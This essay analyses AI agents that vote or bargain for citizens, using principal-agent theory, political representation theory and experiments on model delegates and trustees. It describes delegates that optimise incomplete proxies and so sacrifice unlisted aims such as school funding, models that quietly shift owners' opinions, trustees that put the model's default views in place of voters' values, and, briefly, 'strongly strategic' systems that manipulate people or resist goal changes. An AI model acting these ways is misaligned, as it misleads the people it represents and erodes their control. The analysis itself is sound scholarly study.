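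Most of the Spec nonetheless favours the owner. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. Mowshowitz quotes a warning from the Spec that a model undermines human agency if it "privately decides" what someone really wants. The model should approach questions objectively by default. It can take a side when someone explicitly asks, but it should not infer such a request from what it thinks the person would like to hear. An owner who writes down her views and tells the delegate to vote on them has clearly asked. The case is less clear for Hidalgo's digital twin, which would learn partly from reading habits and purchases. Without an explicit request, it might fall back on the model's default stance, the position it takes when it knows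 nothing about its owner.

OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so the published rules are only a rough guide to the limits an owner would meet in practice.

### What happens when the two principals disagree

Economists call an agent who answers to several principals a common agent. The standard account is Bernheim and Whinston's *Common Agency* (1986), which describes two kinds. In delegated common agency, several parties each choose to use the same agent, as when manufacturers sell their goods through one broker. In intrinsic common agency, the agent already has a decision to make and other parties have some power over how he makes it, as when state and federal governments both tax the same firm. An AI delegate has features of both, because the owner chooses to hand over her vote, while the provider has influence because it built the model.

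In Bernheim and Whinston's model, each principal independently offers the agent payments that depend on the outcome. The agent cares only about the total, so any principal can offset the others' offers and set a different total. In equilibrium, no principal wants to change the total. Bernheim and Whinston proved that if the agent has no preferences about what it does, the outcome is the one the principals would have chosen together, with the highest combined payoff.

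Suppose a bill would make AI companies pay for harm their models cause. A yes vote is worth 10 to the owner, and a no vote is worth 15 to the provider. A delegate acting only for its owner would vote yes, but one with both as principals would vote no, because 15 is more than 10. It would be voting against its owner without shirking. A single vote would rarely be worth that much to a provider, but the provider's choices affect all the delegates built on its model at once.

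Bernheim and Whinston also found that principals can free-ride on one another when the agent must be paid for extra effort. Under certain conditions, each of $J$ principals weighs only $1/J$ of the gain from extra effort against the full extra cost of paying for it, so the agent works less than the principals would jointly like. Software doesn't need to be paid for effort, so the result does not carry over directly. But someone has to pay for computing and testing, and an owner and a provider who would both benefit from a more careful delegate might each leave the expense to the other.

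The theory fits OpenAI's arrangement imperfectly, because the Spec ranks principals instead of having them bid against each other. In Bernheim and Whinston's model, the owner would get her way on the liability bill if a yes were worth 1,000 to her. Under a chain of command, the delegate should refuse anything a root rule prohibits, however much the owner wants it and however little OpenAI cares. Where OpenAI has made no rule, the delegate should obey her even if that goes somewhat against OpenAI's interests. Ranking should therefore lead the delegate to obey her fully on most matters and refuse her on a few, which is probably better for her than a compromise on everything, as long as she knows which matters those few are.

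Sceptics have most reason to worry about influence that isn't written down as a rule, because the owner then has no rule to read or object to. Training affects how a model summarises a bill and which arguments it treats as sound. If the provider's training slanted the model, deliberately or by accident, the slant could affect votes on which the owner formally has the last word. The arrangement would then be more like Bernheim and Whinston's compromise than a chain of command.

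### Instructions that leave things out

Even if the provider had no influence, the owner would still have to tell her delegate what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compared this task with writing a contract. In theory, a principal could write a complete contingent contract, which specifies what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance. Actual contracts fall far short of that. A farmer's agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but neither party means it to hold if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

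Contracts are incomplete for several reasons. The people writing them cannot think of every contingency, and working through even the ones they can imagine takes time. Some terms cannot be described clearly enough for a court to enforce. Sometimes the parties leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield found that AI designers face most of the same difficulties when they specify a reward, the score that a system learns to increase. They concluded that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", and that designers should plan for them.

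A voter briefing a delegate is in a similar position. She doesn't know which bills will come up over the next four years. She might answer thirty questions about her views but not three thousand. She may feel strongly that a certain kind of development would ruin her town but be unable to say what kind. She may also leave foreign policy blank, intending to come back to it, and then forget.

Human agents can handle gaps in their contracts because contracts also have implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a worker paid by contract for each box she carries across a room. If somebody puts a vase in her path, she walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that a court or her employer would hold her responsible for breaking it, and she would feel bad about it anyway. A robot rewarded for moving boxes but not penalized for breaking things would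 ignore the vase.

Language models have weakened this objection considerably since 2018. Because they learn from an enormous amount of human writing, a current model asked to move boxes would hardly need to be told to avoid the vase. But this kind of common sense is less useful in politics, where people disagree about much that matters, than it is for vases, where almost everyone agrees. Suppose an owner has told her delegate to support lower public spending, and a bill would save money by closing the only hospital in her county. Some people who want lower spending would make an exception for the hospital, while others think such exceptions are why spending never falls. Knowing what people generally think doesn't show which view she holds. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield had already warned that norms vary too much between settings for anyone to build the right ones into a machine.

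In a contract dispute, a court independent of both parties fills the gaps in the contract. An AI delegate fills the gaps in what its owner has said with whatever the model has learned, and the provider chose the training. The provider's influence should therefore be greatest where the owner has said least, so the two sceptical arguments reinforce each other.

### When a better optimiser does more harm

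Gaps in the instructions matter because a delegate pursuing the aims it has heard about can take money and time away from those it hasn't. Public money and legislative time are limited, so getting more of one thing usually means giving up another. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out what happens when an agent pursues an incomplete list of a principal's aims under such limits.

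They describe the state of the world by $L$ attributes, $s = (s_1, \dots, s_L)$. The principal's utility $U(s)$ rises with each one. A constraint, $C(s) \le 0$, rules out having more of everything, and each attribute has a floor $b_i$ below which it cannot fall. The agent maximises a proxy, a substitute for the principal's utility that depends on only $J$ of the attributes, with $J < L$. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that if the agent settles on some final state $s^*$, every omitted attribute $k$ ends up at its floor:

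$$s_k^* = b_k$$

The proof is that an agent has not finished optimizing if an omitted attribute is still above its floor. The agent could reduce that attribute, use the freed resources to increase something on its list, and get a higher score.

Consider an owner who cares equally about tax relief, housing and schools, with diminishing returns to each. If $t$, $h$ and $e$ are the amounts that go to them, her utility is

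$$U = \sqrt{t} + \sqrt{h} + \sqrt{e}$$

At present each gets 3, which gives her 5.20. The budget then rises to 12, and her delegate must divide it. She has told it about taxes and housing but forgot to mention schools, so it maximises only $\sqrt{t} + \sqrt{h}$. The table shows what happens as the delegate improves its score.

| Tax relief | Housing | Schools | Delegate's score | Owner's utility |
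|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| 4.5 | 4.5 | 3 | 4.24 | 5.97 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.47 | 5.89 |
| 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 | 4.69 | 5.69 |
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 4.90 | 4.90 |

The delegate first spends the new money, and the owner gains. Once that money runs out, it can raise its score only by taking money from schools. It ends at 6, 6 and 0, which leaves her worse off than before even though the budget has grown by a third. An equal split would have given her 6.00, and a less thorough delegate that stopped at the second row would have given her almost as much.

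Leaving something out does not always do this much harm. If the law guaranteed schools a minimum of 1, the delegate would have to stop at the fourth row, and the owner would still be better off than at the start. With a minimum of only 0.1, she would be almost exactly as well off as at the start.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives two conditions under which an agent with any incomplete proxy will eventually push the principal's utility below any given level. First, for every level $u$, the set of feasible states that give her at least $u$ must be compact, which roughly means that if the world moves far enough in any direction, it becomes either impossible or worse than $u$. Second, the lower limit on at least one omitted attribute must be low enough. When the first condition holds, the usual reason is diminishing returns. They proved that it holds when utility and the constraint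 are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, an extra unit of any attribute always uses up at least some minimum amount of the constraint, and the utility gained per unit of constraint used shrinks towards zero.

The schools example doesn't meet the condition on the floor, because spending on schools cannot go below zero and so the damage stops at 4.90. Leaving out public debt is more dangerous because debt can keep growing. A delegate that had no information about its owner's worries about debt could go on borrowing to pay for everything else on her list.

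Both theorems assume that the agent's instructions never change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two ways to relax this setup. The agent could leave everything its principal didn't mention unchanged, which in the example means stopping at the second row, with 5.97. They admit that this is hard to do when the set of attributes is large and unknown. In politics, it would also bias every delegate towards the status quo on subjects its owner had overlooked. Alternatively, the principal could check the results at regular intervals and revise the instructions. That can guarantee improvement, but only up to a point, and only if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly enough for her to react. Lavi's owners can change their agents whenever they like, but this helps only if they notice what has happened to the schools.

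### Votes, drafts and bargains

The harm also depends on what the delegate is allowed to do. Dividing a whole budget is an unusually broad power. Most proposals for AI delegates begin with yes-or-no votes on bills that other people have written, where an incomplete list of aims does less damage. Suppose the current split is 3, 3 and 3, and a bill would change it to 4, 4 and 1. The delegate votes yes because its score would rise from 3.46 to 4.00, but if the bill passes, its owner's utility falls from 5.20 to 5.00. Her loss is limited to what the bill proposes, and few legislators would sponsor a bill to abolish school funding. The delegate also casts only one of the votes that decide whether the bill passes.

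This protection applies to each vote separately. If a later bill moved the last 1 from schools to taxes and housing, the delegate would support it too, and her utility would fall to 4.24.

A delegate that drafts proposals can choose any feasible option, which is how it arrives at 6, 6 and 0. Bargaining can be worse. Suppose we start again from 3, 3 and 3, and another voter's delegate offers 0.1 more for housing in exchange for all 3 of the schools money, which it wants for roads. A delegate that doesn't know its owner cares about schools treats this as a free gain and accepts. Its owner's utility drops to 3.49. This is worse than the drafting example because nearly all the schools money goes to somebody else instead of to other things she values.

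Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell excluded cases like this from their more hopeful results by assuming an efficient agent, one that reduces an omitted attribute only to put everything this frees up into the listed ones. Without that assumption, they found, only switching the agent off immediately guarantees against a loss. The assumption is likely to fail in a negotiation, because the other side is trying to get as much as it can for as little as possible. An incomplete brief is therefore most dangerous in the proposals where delegates argue and trade for their owners, which many supporters find the most exciting.

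### Whether agency theory fits software at all

Principal-agent theory was developed for people, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledged that this makes it harder to apply to AI. A human agent has his own aims, so the principal has to give him a reason to put hers first. The designer of an AI system chooses its goal, so in principle the system's goal matches the designer's and it needs no incentive. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also thought that economists' explanations based on bargaining over contract terms applied less well to AI, since people don't negotiate with a machine about its reward.

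They answered that a conflict of interest can arise even if the system has no interests in the ordinary sense. Once its reward differs from what people value, it will take actions that raise the reward but leave people worse off, much as a self-interested agent would. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield called such systems "weakly strategic". They reserved "strongly strategic" for systems that would manipulate people or resist changes to their own goals, and were much less sure what economics could contribute there. The delegate that emptied the schools budget, without any hostility toward schools, is weakly strategic.

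Economists have also disagreed about whether more capable agents are less faithful. Robin Hanson argued in 2019 that the research on agency gave no particular reason to think so. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, who reviewed that research in 2020, replied in effect that its models seldom include an agent much more capable than its principal, so the absence of such a result proves little. Greater capability in an AI delegate probably has both benefits and risks for its owner. A stronger model should be better at guessing that an owner with two children at the local school cares about the school's budget, but if it guesses wrong, it will also be better at finding money to take from that budget.

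Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem may not fully apply here, because it assumes that the delegate maximises a fixed score, and an agent built on a language model usually doesn't have one. It reads a description of its owner and writes a plausible answer. If the description mentioned only taxes and housing, the agent would probably attribute ordinary views about schools to her and leave school spending at 3 rather than cut it to zero.

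That would suit the owner in the example well. But a second owner might have given the same description because she really doesn't care about schools. She would get 4.90 from the split of 6, 6 and 0, and only 4.24 if the delegate protected the schools budget. The delegate cannot tell from the description which of the two owners it represents. Assuming that an owner has ordinary views about schools is better than assuming she has none, but those ordinary views come from the model's training. An owner with unusual opinions would lose most from this assumption, and she may also have the most to gain from a representative of her own.

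The parts of agency theory that depend on motives therefore transfer poorly to AI delegates, and it would take experiments to find out whether any current model has motives of its own. The problems in this section arise either way. A delegate that misses its owner's concern for schools has made a learning error, however energetically it acts on what it did learn. A delegate that declines to campaign for her because OpenAI prohibits campaigning has understood both principals and, rather than shirking, has obeyed the one with more authority.

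An owner can reduce learning error by telling her delegate more about herself, but that won't override a root rule set by the provider. To avoid the rule she would have to switch providers, which helps only if the new one has set different limits. Companies that face the same regulators and the same risk of bad publicity may well set similar limits.

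## Whether a faithful agent should follow opinions or use judgment

Optimists and sceptics about AI delegates mostly agree that a good one would act on its owner's political views. A third group of writers doubts that standard. People sometimes want policies that would harm them, their representatives often know more than they do, and many of their opinions may be too weak or too recent to be worth copying. If so, a delegate could match its owner's opinions perfectly and still represent her badly.

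### Burke's case against instructions

In his 1774 *Speech to the Electors of Bristol*, Edmund Burke told the voters who had just elected him to Parliament that he would not accept binding instructions from them, though Bristol's other new member favoured the practice. Burke promised to give their wishes great weight and to put their interests before his own, but he would not give up his judgment. He said a representative "betrays, instead of serving" his constituents if he sacrifices his judgment to their opinion.

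Burke thought governing was a matter of reasoning, so it made no sense to decide before the discussion. If voters gave members binding instructions, one group would hear the arguments while another, perhaps three hundred miles away, made the decision. He also thought Parliament was the assembly of one nation with one interest, so a member's job was not to fight for his own town. If Bristol wanted something that would hurt the rest of the country, its member should oppose it just as any other member should.

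An AI delegate could send its owner the arguments about a bill within seconds, so distance is less of an obstacle than it was in Burke's time, but her attention is limited. If the delegate reads a 900-page bill and finds a clause that would close her local hospital, it has relevant information that she lacks, as Burke had information that his constituents lacked. It can ask her, but an owner with time to study every such question would have little need for a delegate.

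Burke's argument about the nation is harder to apply. In *The Concept of Representation*, the political theorist Hanna Pitkin (1967) explained that Burke saw interests as objective, and attached to trades and places more than to people. Birmingham elected no members of Parliament, but Burke thought Bristol's members represented it because the two shared a trading interest. He almost never wrote about an individual's interest, so his theory offers little guidance for an agent with one owner.

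If every citizen had such an agent, none of the agents would have the job Burke gave representatives, which was to look after the whole country. The result need not be selfish, because political opinions are often about what is good for other people. If an owner wants higher taxes on people like herself, a delegate that followed her opinion would be more public-spirited than one that protected her income.

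Burke also expected members to deliberate, and deliberation works best when members bring different judgments to the debate. A million AI delegates relying on one underlying model's judgment would bring much less variety than a few hundred members of Parliament.

### Mandate, independence and a single owner

Pitkin called the dispute between Burke and his colleague the mandate-independence controversy, and argued that both sides were right about part of what representation means. To represent someone is to make her present although she is absent. A representative must therefore do more than carry her messages, but he can't ignore her wishes, because that would leave her out. Pitkin concluded that he must act in her interest but in a way that is "responsive to the principal's wishes", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*. Her interest and her wishes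 should not normally conflict, but he owes her an explanation when they do.

One of Pitkin's examples shows that the difficulty remains even with a single principal. Jones is bad with figures, so he sends a representative to a financial conference. The representative could try to decide as Jones would, but Jones would despair at the numbers and probably choose wrongly. Nobody would want a representative to reproduce that mistake.

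Any delegate that learns by predicting its owner's choices has a serious problem, because it will also learn to repeat her mistakes. Suppose a ballot measure is worded so confusingly that she would vote yes, believing it does the opposite of what it does. A delegate that predicted her votes perfectly would also vote yes, and would make the same mistake every time similar wording came up.

Suzanne Dovi wrote in an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry that Pitkin never adequately specified how to identify people's interests and instead judged representatives by the reasons they give for departing from their constituents' preferences. A language model can easily supply reasons for every vote, but it can write a plausible reason for nearly anything, so its owner would need some other way to check whether a reason was good.

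Andrew Rehfeld (2009) argued in *Representation Rethought* that the words "trustee" and "delegate" combine three separate questions: whether the representative seeks the good of everyone or only of some, whether he relies on his own judgment or someone else's, and whether he is more or less responsive to the prospect of sanctions, such as losing an election. Since each question has two possible answers, there are eight possible types of representative instead of two. The table applies these distinctions to Burke, to the instructed member he refused to be, and to two versions of an AI delegate.

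| Representative | Whose good it seeks | Whose judgment decides | Effect of sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burke's ideal member | The nation's | His own | Weak |
| Member under instructions | His constituency's | His constituents' | Strong |
| AI delegate that follows opinions | Whatever its owner's opinions favour | Its owner's | None to rely on |
| AI delegate that uses judgment | Usually its owner's | The model's | None to rely on |

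An AI delegate that follows its owner's opinions fits neither traditional type. It defers to her as an instructed member would, but not because it fears dismissal. She can still dismiss it, as Bristol's voters could dismiss Burke. He acted against their wishes on several issues, and by 1780 he had so little chance of winning that he withdrew and took a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. The threat of dismissal had not changed his conduct, but the voters' power still let them stop him from representing the city. They knew they disagreed with him because he told them so, and an owner would likewise need to know whether she disagrees with her delegate.

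Judgment can also be divided more finely than Rehfeld's scheme requires, into judgments about facts and judgments about values. An owner might trust the model's estimate of how much a fuel tax would reduce emissions but want it to follow her own view of whether the reduction is worth the cost. Such a delegate would avoid Jones's mistake without replacing the owner's values. In practice the two kinds of judgment are hard to separate, because a prediction about a tax depends partly on which effects someone thought important enough to predict.

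### When there is no opinion to follow

A delegate can defer to its owner's judgment on an issue only if she has one. Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), concluded that most Americans had none on many issues. He used interviews in which the same people answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 expected if they had all answered by tossing a coin. Converse estimated from voting records that about 18 in 20 members of Congress would take the same side both times.

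Converse found that people's answers in the first interview predicted their answers in the third as well as their answers in the second did. If people had simply been changing their minds, the second interview should have predicted the third better, because less time had passed. He could explain the result if there were two groups, one with opinions that never changed and one that answered at random. Either earlier answer would predict the third perfectly for people with fixed opinions and not at all for people answering at random.

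If $s$ is the share of people with a fixed opinion and everyone else tosses a coin, the share who give the same answer twice is

$$s + \frac{1-s}{2}$$

Setting this equal to 13/20 gives $s = 0.3$, so on this rough calculation 30 percent of people had a real opinion on a typical question. Converse estimated that fewer than 20 percent had one on whether government or private business should provide things like housing and electric power. The two-group model fitted that question almost perfectly. It fitted other questions less well, probably because a few people had genuinely changed their minds.

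If an owner answers a question at random, the delegate will still record her answer. It might then vote for public housing for years because of what she happened to say one afternoon. Asking her again would help, but the delegate may need to ask several times, because a person answering a yes-or-no question at random has a one in two chance of giving the same answer twice and a one in eight chance of giving it four times in a row.

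Converse considered the objection that the questions were badly written. He found that people who had shown an interest in a subject without being asked about it gave much steadier answers to the same questions. Some later researchers still attributed the instability to measurement error, meaning that people had real views which the surveys recorded imprecisely. If so, an AI delegate could do much better than the surveys by interviewing its owner at length. But if the owner has no view on a subject, a longer interview will only produce more answers that don't reflect a real opinion.

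Opinions can also be stable because they come from a politician the voter already supports. Gabriel Lenz found in his book *Follow the Leader*, which he summarised in YouGov's *Informed Voters Should See Psychiatrists* (2012), that voters' existing policy views rarely led them to change their vote or their opinion of a candidate during a campaign. They usually chose a candidate for some other reason, such as the state of the economy that year, and then adopted the candidate's policies as their own. *Democracy for Realists* (2016), by Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels, makes the related argument that people vote mainly from group and party loyalties and often get their policy views from those loyalties too.

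Suppose a woman supports a candidate because wages are rising and then adopts his opposition to a trade treaty. Her AI delegate records that she opposes the treaty. A year later the candidate changes his mind, and she would have followed him if she had noticed. The delegate is now faithful to an opinion she adopted only because he held it. It might represent her better if she told it to vote however he recommends, which would be a sensible instruction from a busy person who trusts him, but the delegate would then give her very little that an ordinary party doesn't already provide.

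### A delegate that changes its owner's mind

Politicians mostly reach voters through speeches, news and advertisements. An AI delegate would talk to its owner privately, perhaps every day, and there is good evidence that conversations with AI change political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports experiments in which British adults exchanged two to ten rounds of messages with a language model instructed to move them towards a particular position, and rated their agreement with political statements before and afterwards. With GPT-4o, conversation moved them 2.94 percentage points further than a written message from the same model, an increase of 41 percent. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 3.60 points, or 52 percent. These figures imply that conversation moved people about 10 points in total, and the written message about 7.

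Between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect of talking to GPT-4o remained a month later, so a 10-point change would shrink to about 4 points. Those conversations had at most ten rounds of messages, whereas an owner might talk to her delegate again the next morning. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) extends the evidence from attitudes to actions. In its experiments on a range of political topics, conversations with AI had sizable effects on what people did.

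Unlike the models in the British experiments, an honest delegate would not be trying to persuade, so its influence should be smaller, perhaps much smaller. But it can't avoid having some, because it has to decide which bills to mention, how to summarise them and which objections to include. If its default stance affects those choices, it might gradually change its owner's views without anyone intending it to.

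This would make a delegate look more faithful than it is. Suppose an owner tests her delegate on 100 past bills and they disagree on 28. They discuss politics for six months, and she adopts its position on 8 of the 28. If she repeats the test, they will disagree on only 20. The delegate will seem to have learned her views better, when in fact only her views have changed. She could detect this by keeping her answers from before she started using it, but she would still have to decide whether her new opinions were an improvement.

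Some political theorists, known as constructivists, hold that people don't bring finished preferences to their representatives, and that being represented helps form those preferences. Jane Mansbridge, whose selection model relies on choosing agents who already share one's aims, wanted agents and the people who choose them to keep questioning each other to find out whether they still agreed. An owner who has never thought about water policy will need somebody to explain it before she can have an opinion worth following. But in explaining it, a delegate could lead her to its own opinion. Politicians also try to shape people's opinions, but they do it in public, and their opponents answer them. A delegate's owner might hear only one side, and a widely used model could push millions of owners in the same direction.

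### Opinions that are worth following

Converse thought that people did have some political opinions. He found that the public was divided into many small "issue publics", each made up of people who cared about a particular controversy. Someone might have firm views on racial policy and none on foreign aid. People's party loyalty was far more stable than their opinions on policy, and they gave steadier answers about school desegregation and jobs than about foreign aid.

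John Zaller argued in his earlier work that political elites largely shape public opinion. He later conceded that this account had left out issue publics and other voters whose attitudes were harder to shape and did not always show up in survey answers. He still thought that most of the influence ran from elites to the public.

The objection from weak opinions is therefore much stronger on some issues than on others, and those issues vary by owner. A delegate could allow for this better than a ballot paper can. It could follow its owner closely on abortion, where she has held the same view for twenty years, and treat her remark about water policy as little more than a guess. Converse also found that when people cared about two issues, their views on them tended to fit together, so a delegate might reasonably infer one view from the other. It would have much less reason to do this for someone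 who cared about neither issue.

When the owner has no settled view on an issue, the delegate could abstain, ask her, copy a person or party she trusts, or work out what would be best for her. Only the last option requires the delegate to use much judgment of its own, and an experiment has tested what happens when it does.

### Models as trustees

In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Suyash Fulay, Jocelyn Zhu and Michiel Bakker compared models that predicted how a voter would vote with models that judged what would benefit the voter. The paper first appeared in 2025, and a computational linguistics conference published it in March 2026. The researchers had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary Americans: 39 Democrats, 36 Republicans and 25 independents. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku then voted on behalf of each one.

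The proposals covered contested subjects such as abortion, immigration and the minimum wage, and five subjects on which experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination. The researchers mention fifteen contested topics in their description of the method but list ten in the published results. Each proposal had a second version with roughly the opposite meaning, to check whether the wording affected the votes. The researchers also asked each model, without giving it a biography, whether it would support the proposal and whether the proposal would benefit society, and treated its answers as its default stance.

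In the delegate condition, the model predicted the person's vote, using five different prompts. In the trustee condition, the model never chose a vote directly. It scored from 0 to 100 how good a yes and a no would be for the person, in the short term and in the long term. The researchers combined the two scores using a weight $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:

$$U(\alpha) = \alpha\,u_{\text{short}} + (1-\alpha)\,u_{\text{long}}$$

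The trustee voted yes if the total for yes was higher. Maria, one of the imaginary voters, was a Republican who managed an arts organisation and cared for her elderly parents. On universal healthcare, Claude scored a yes vote 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and a no vote 75 in the short term and 50 in the long term. If the short-term weight, $\alpha$, is 0.8, yes totals 58 and no totals 70, so the trustee votes no. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, yes wins by 67 to 55. The vote changes when $\alpha$ falls below one half. As a delegate, Claude had predicted that Maria would vote no because of her belief in limited government.

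Half of the trustee prompts used a different timescale, with the model scoring six consecutive five-year periods. The researchers set each period's weight to the previous period's weight times a constant discount factor. With a factor of 0.5, the last period counts for only 1/32 as much as the first. With a factor of 1, all six count equally, which gives the future the most weight.

On contested subjects, trustees that gave most weight to the long term agreed with the model's default stance more often than delegates did. The table gives the percentage of votes that matched the default.

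| Votes | As delegate | As long-term trustee |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57 | 72 |
| Claude Haiku | 65 | 78 |
| GPT-4o | 63 | 83 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62 | 73 |
| Republican profiles | 19 | 62 |
| Independent profiles | 78 | 81 |
| Democratic profiles | 92 | 86 |
| Income under $50,000 | 54 | 76 |
| Income over $100,000 | 73 | 78 |

Average support for increasing immigration across the four models rose from 59 percent to 92 percent. Republican profiles account for most of the overall change. The gap between Republicans and Democrats in how often they agreed with the default was 73 points when the models acted as delegates, but only 24 points when they acted as trustees. Such trustees in a legislature would disagree with one another much less than the people they represented, because the model's judgment would have replaced some of those people's own. Fulay, Zhu and Bakker warned that widespread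 use of trustees could concentrate power in the companies that provide the models.

The trustees also moved closer to expert opinion. Support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75 percent to almost 100 percent, and agreement with experts across all five subjects rose from 68 to 87 percent for Republican profiles. This is the main evidence for letting a model use its judgment, and on its own it would be encouraging.

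### Better judgment or the model's own opinions

The experiment can't show that good reasoning moved the trustees towards the experts. Four models gave 40 default answers to ten wordings covering the five expert subjects, and 39 of those answers already agreed with the experts. The exception was Claude Sonnet's answer to one wording about genetically modified food. A trustee that reasoned carefully about each voter would therefore have voted almost identically to one that repeated the model's default.

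Agreement with the default on contested subjects does not prove bias. The default stance came from a question about what was good for society, while the trustee question was about what was good for one person, and sometimes the two have the same answer. It is hard to call GPT-4o biased for thinking that a universal pension would help Margaret, an imaginary Republican in poor health who was supporting her daughter and grandchildren. Claude Sonnet's default stance was against raising the minimum wage, but as a trustee it supported an increase for 72 percent of the profiles, so it was evidently doing more than repeating its default.

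The immigration result is more suspicious, since more immigration would not obviously benefit 92 percent of a varied group of Americans personally. Part of the 33-point rise may come from the wording, because when the proposal was to reduce immigration instead, opposition rose by only 18 points, from 70 to 88 percent. Some of the models tended to favour whatever was proposed. As a trustee, GPT-4o mini supported allowing genetically modified food for every profile and banning it for 97 percent of them. Fulay, Zhu and Bakker suspected that the model was too weak to estimate people's interests reliably.

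The trustee prompts also defined a person's interests narrowly, as benefit or well-being, and several listed things such as money, relationships and career. Maria's belief in limited government counted for little unless the model included it in her well-being. Someone who votes against her own financial interest on principle may fully understand the consequences. A trustee that votes the other way on her behalf has then replaced her values, even if all its predictions are right. A fairer test of judgment would be to ask the model how she would vote if she had studied the bill.

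The largest weakness is that GPT-4o invented the voters, so nobody can say whether the delegates predicted their votes correctly or whether the trustees served them well. If GPT-4o wrote the Republicans as caricatures, the delegates would have been too predictable, and the difference between delegates and trustees would be partly an artefact. The profiles and subjects were also all American.

The four models are well behind those of late 2026, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on current ones. On contested subjects, the larger model from each company had a bigger gap between trustee and delegate (15 points versus 13 for Claude, and 20 versus 10 for GPT-4o), but two pairs of models are too few to establish a trend. A newer model might better predict how a bill would affect a particular person, but it could also have firmer views of its own.

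To tell the two apart, researchers would need to test expert topics on which the model's default was wrong, and have real voters study a proposal and vote again. If well-informed Republicans moved towards the trustee's vote, that would suggest the trustee had anticipated their considered opinions. If they studied the evidence and still voted no, the 43-point shift among the Republican profiles would look much more like the model's politics than theirs.

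## How accurately a delegate learns its owner's views

An AI delegate needs an accurate picture of its owner's views even if she wants it to use its own judgment, because it has to know what she values. *From Delegates to Trustees* could not test how accurately a delegate learns those views, because GPT-4o had invented the voters. Other researchers have compared delegates with real people, but they define a match differently and use different baselines, so a score of 62 or 85 percent means little without those details.

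### Copying the person or reaching the same result

One way to test a representative is to check whether it says what its owner would have said. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argued that this test is too strict, because the same point in different words can have the same effect on a discussion. The test can also be too lenient when a discussion has several rounds, because a small difference in the representative's first statement changes the replies, and the errors can build up from there.

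Jarrett and colleagues therefore judge a representative by where the decision process ends:

$$R(\pi^*, \tilde{\pi}) = \max_{\tau,\, Q}\; \mathcal{L}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\pi^*, \tau)}\,Q(\omega),\;\; \mathbb{E}_{\omega \sim f(\tilde{\pi}, \tau)}\,Q(\omega)\Big)$$

Here $\pi^*$ is how the participants would behave in person, and $\tilde{\pi}$ is how the group behaves when a representative replaces one or more of them. The decision procedure $\tau$ might be a vote or a mediated discussion, and $f$ gives the probability of each outcome $\omega$. $Q$ is what an outcome is worth to each participant, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the possible outcomes, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the gap between the averages for $\pi^*$ and $\tilde{\pi}$. The formula takes the largest gap over all the procedures and valuations under consideration. Jarrett and colleagues call the result "representativity",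 although a lower number is better and zero is perfect.

Suppose an owner would have persuaded her council to adopt a plan worth 7 to her. If her delegate gets the council to adopt a different plan that is also worth 7 to her, the gap for her is zero, even if the delegate used none of her arguments. If it repeats her arguments word for word but at the wrong moment, and the council adopts a plan worth 4 to her, the gap is 3.

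Jarrett and colleagues used records of 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in the United Kingdom. Groups of three to five people tried to agree on a statement about a political question, such as whether to tax large fortunes. Each person wrote an opinion, an AI mediator drafted a group statement, each person criticised the draft, and the mediator revised it. The researchers trained models of 1 billion and 30 billion parameters to write the criticisms, then tested them on people and questions absent from the training data. The models received the person's opinion on the question under discussion, along with that person's opinions and criticisms from other discussions.

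One participant supported a wealth tax but warned that rich people would leave if it were too severe. The larger trained model made the same point on his behalf, but the smaller one wrote that it agreed with the draft and that the draft captured the nuances well. Overall, criticisms from the trained models led to final statements worth about as much to the participants as the originals, while criticisms from untrained models led to clearly worse ones.

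Another language model, rather than the participants, estimated the value of the statements. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledged that human endorsement is the firmest test. They also found that when a representative replaced only one person, a second AI judge barely distinguished good representatives from bad ones, probably because the mediator tended to disregard unusual criticisms. This is a weakness of judging by outcomes, because a delegate that never raises its owner's objection looks perfectly faithful if the group would have ignored the objection anyway. The formula guards against this by taking the worst case over many procedures, but the experiment used only one mediator.

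Results from Anthis and colleagues suggest how much of a good outcome is due to the delegate. In one set of discussions among agents for simulated people, the group's final budget scored 75.0 out of 100 for similarity to a given person's preferred budget, compared with 68.8 for groups in which that person had no agent. The agent's presence therefore added about 6 points, in groups of five where no single agent was likely to change the result much.

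### A class of thirty delegates

*Training AI to Govern for Us* (Hall, Fleming and Mayhew, 2026) describes a more direct test with about thirty undergraduates at Stanford's business school. The students voted yes or no on ten real shareholder proposals without knowing what their votes were for. The next week, each student trained a delegate by talking to it. The software saved the student's answers from that conversation in a file and put the file in the prompt of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, which then voted on the same ten proposals. The delegates matched their students on 62 percent of votes on average, and two matched on all ten.

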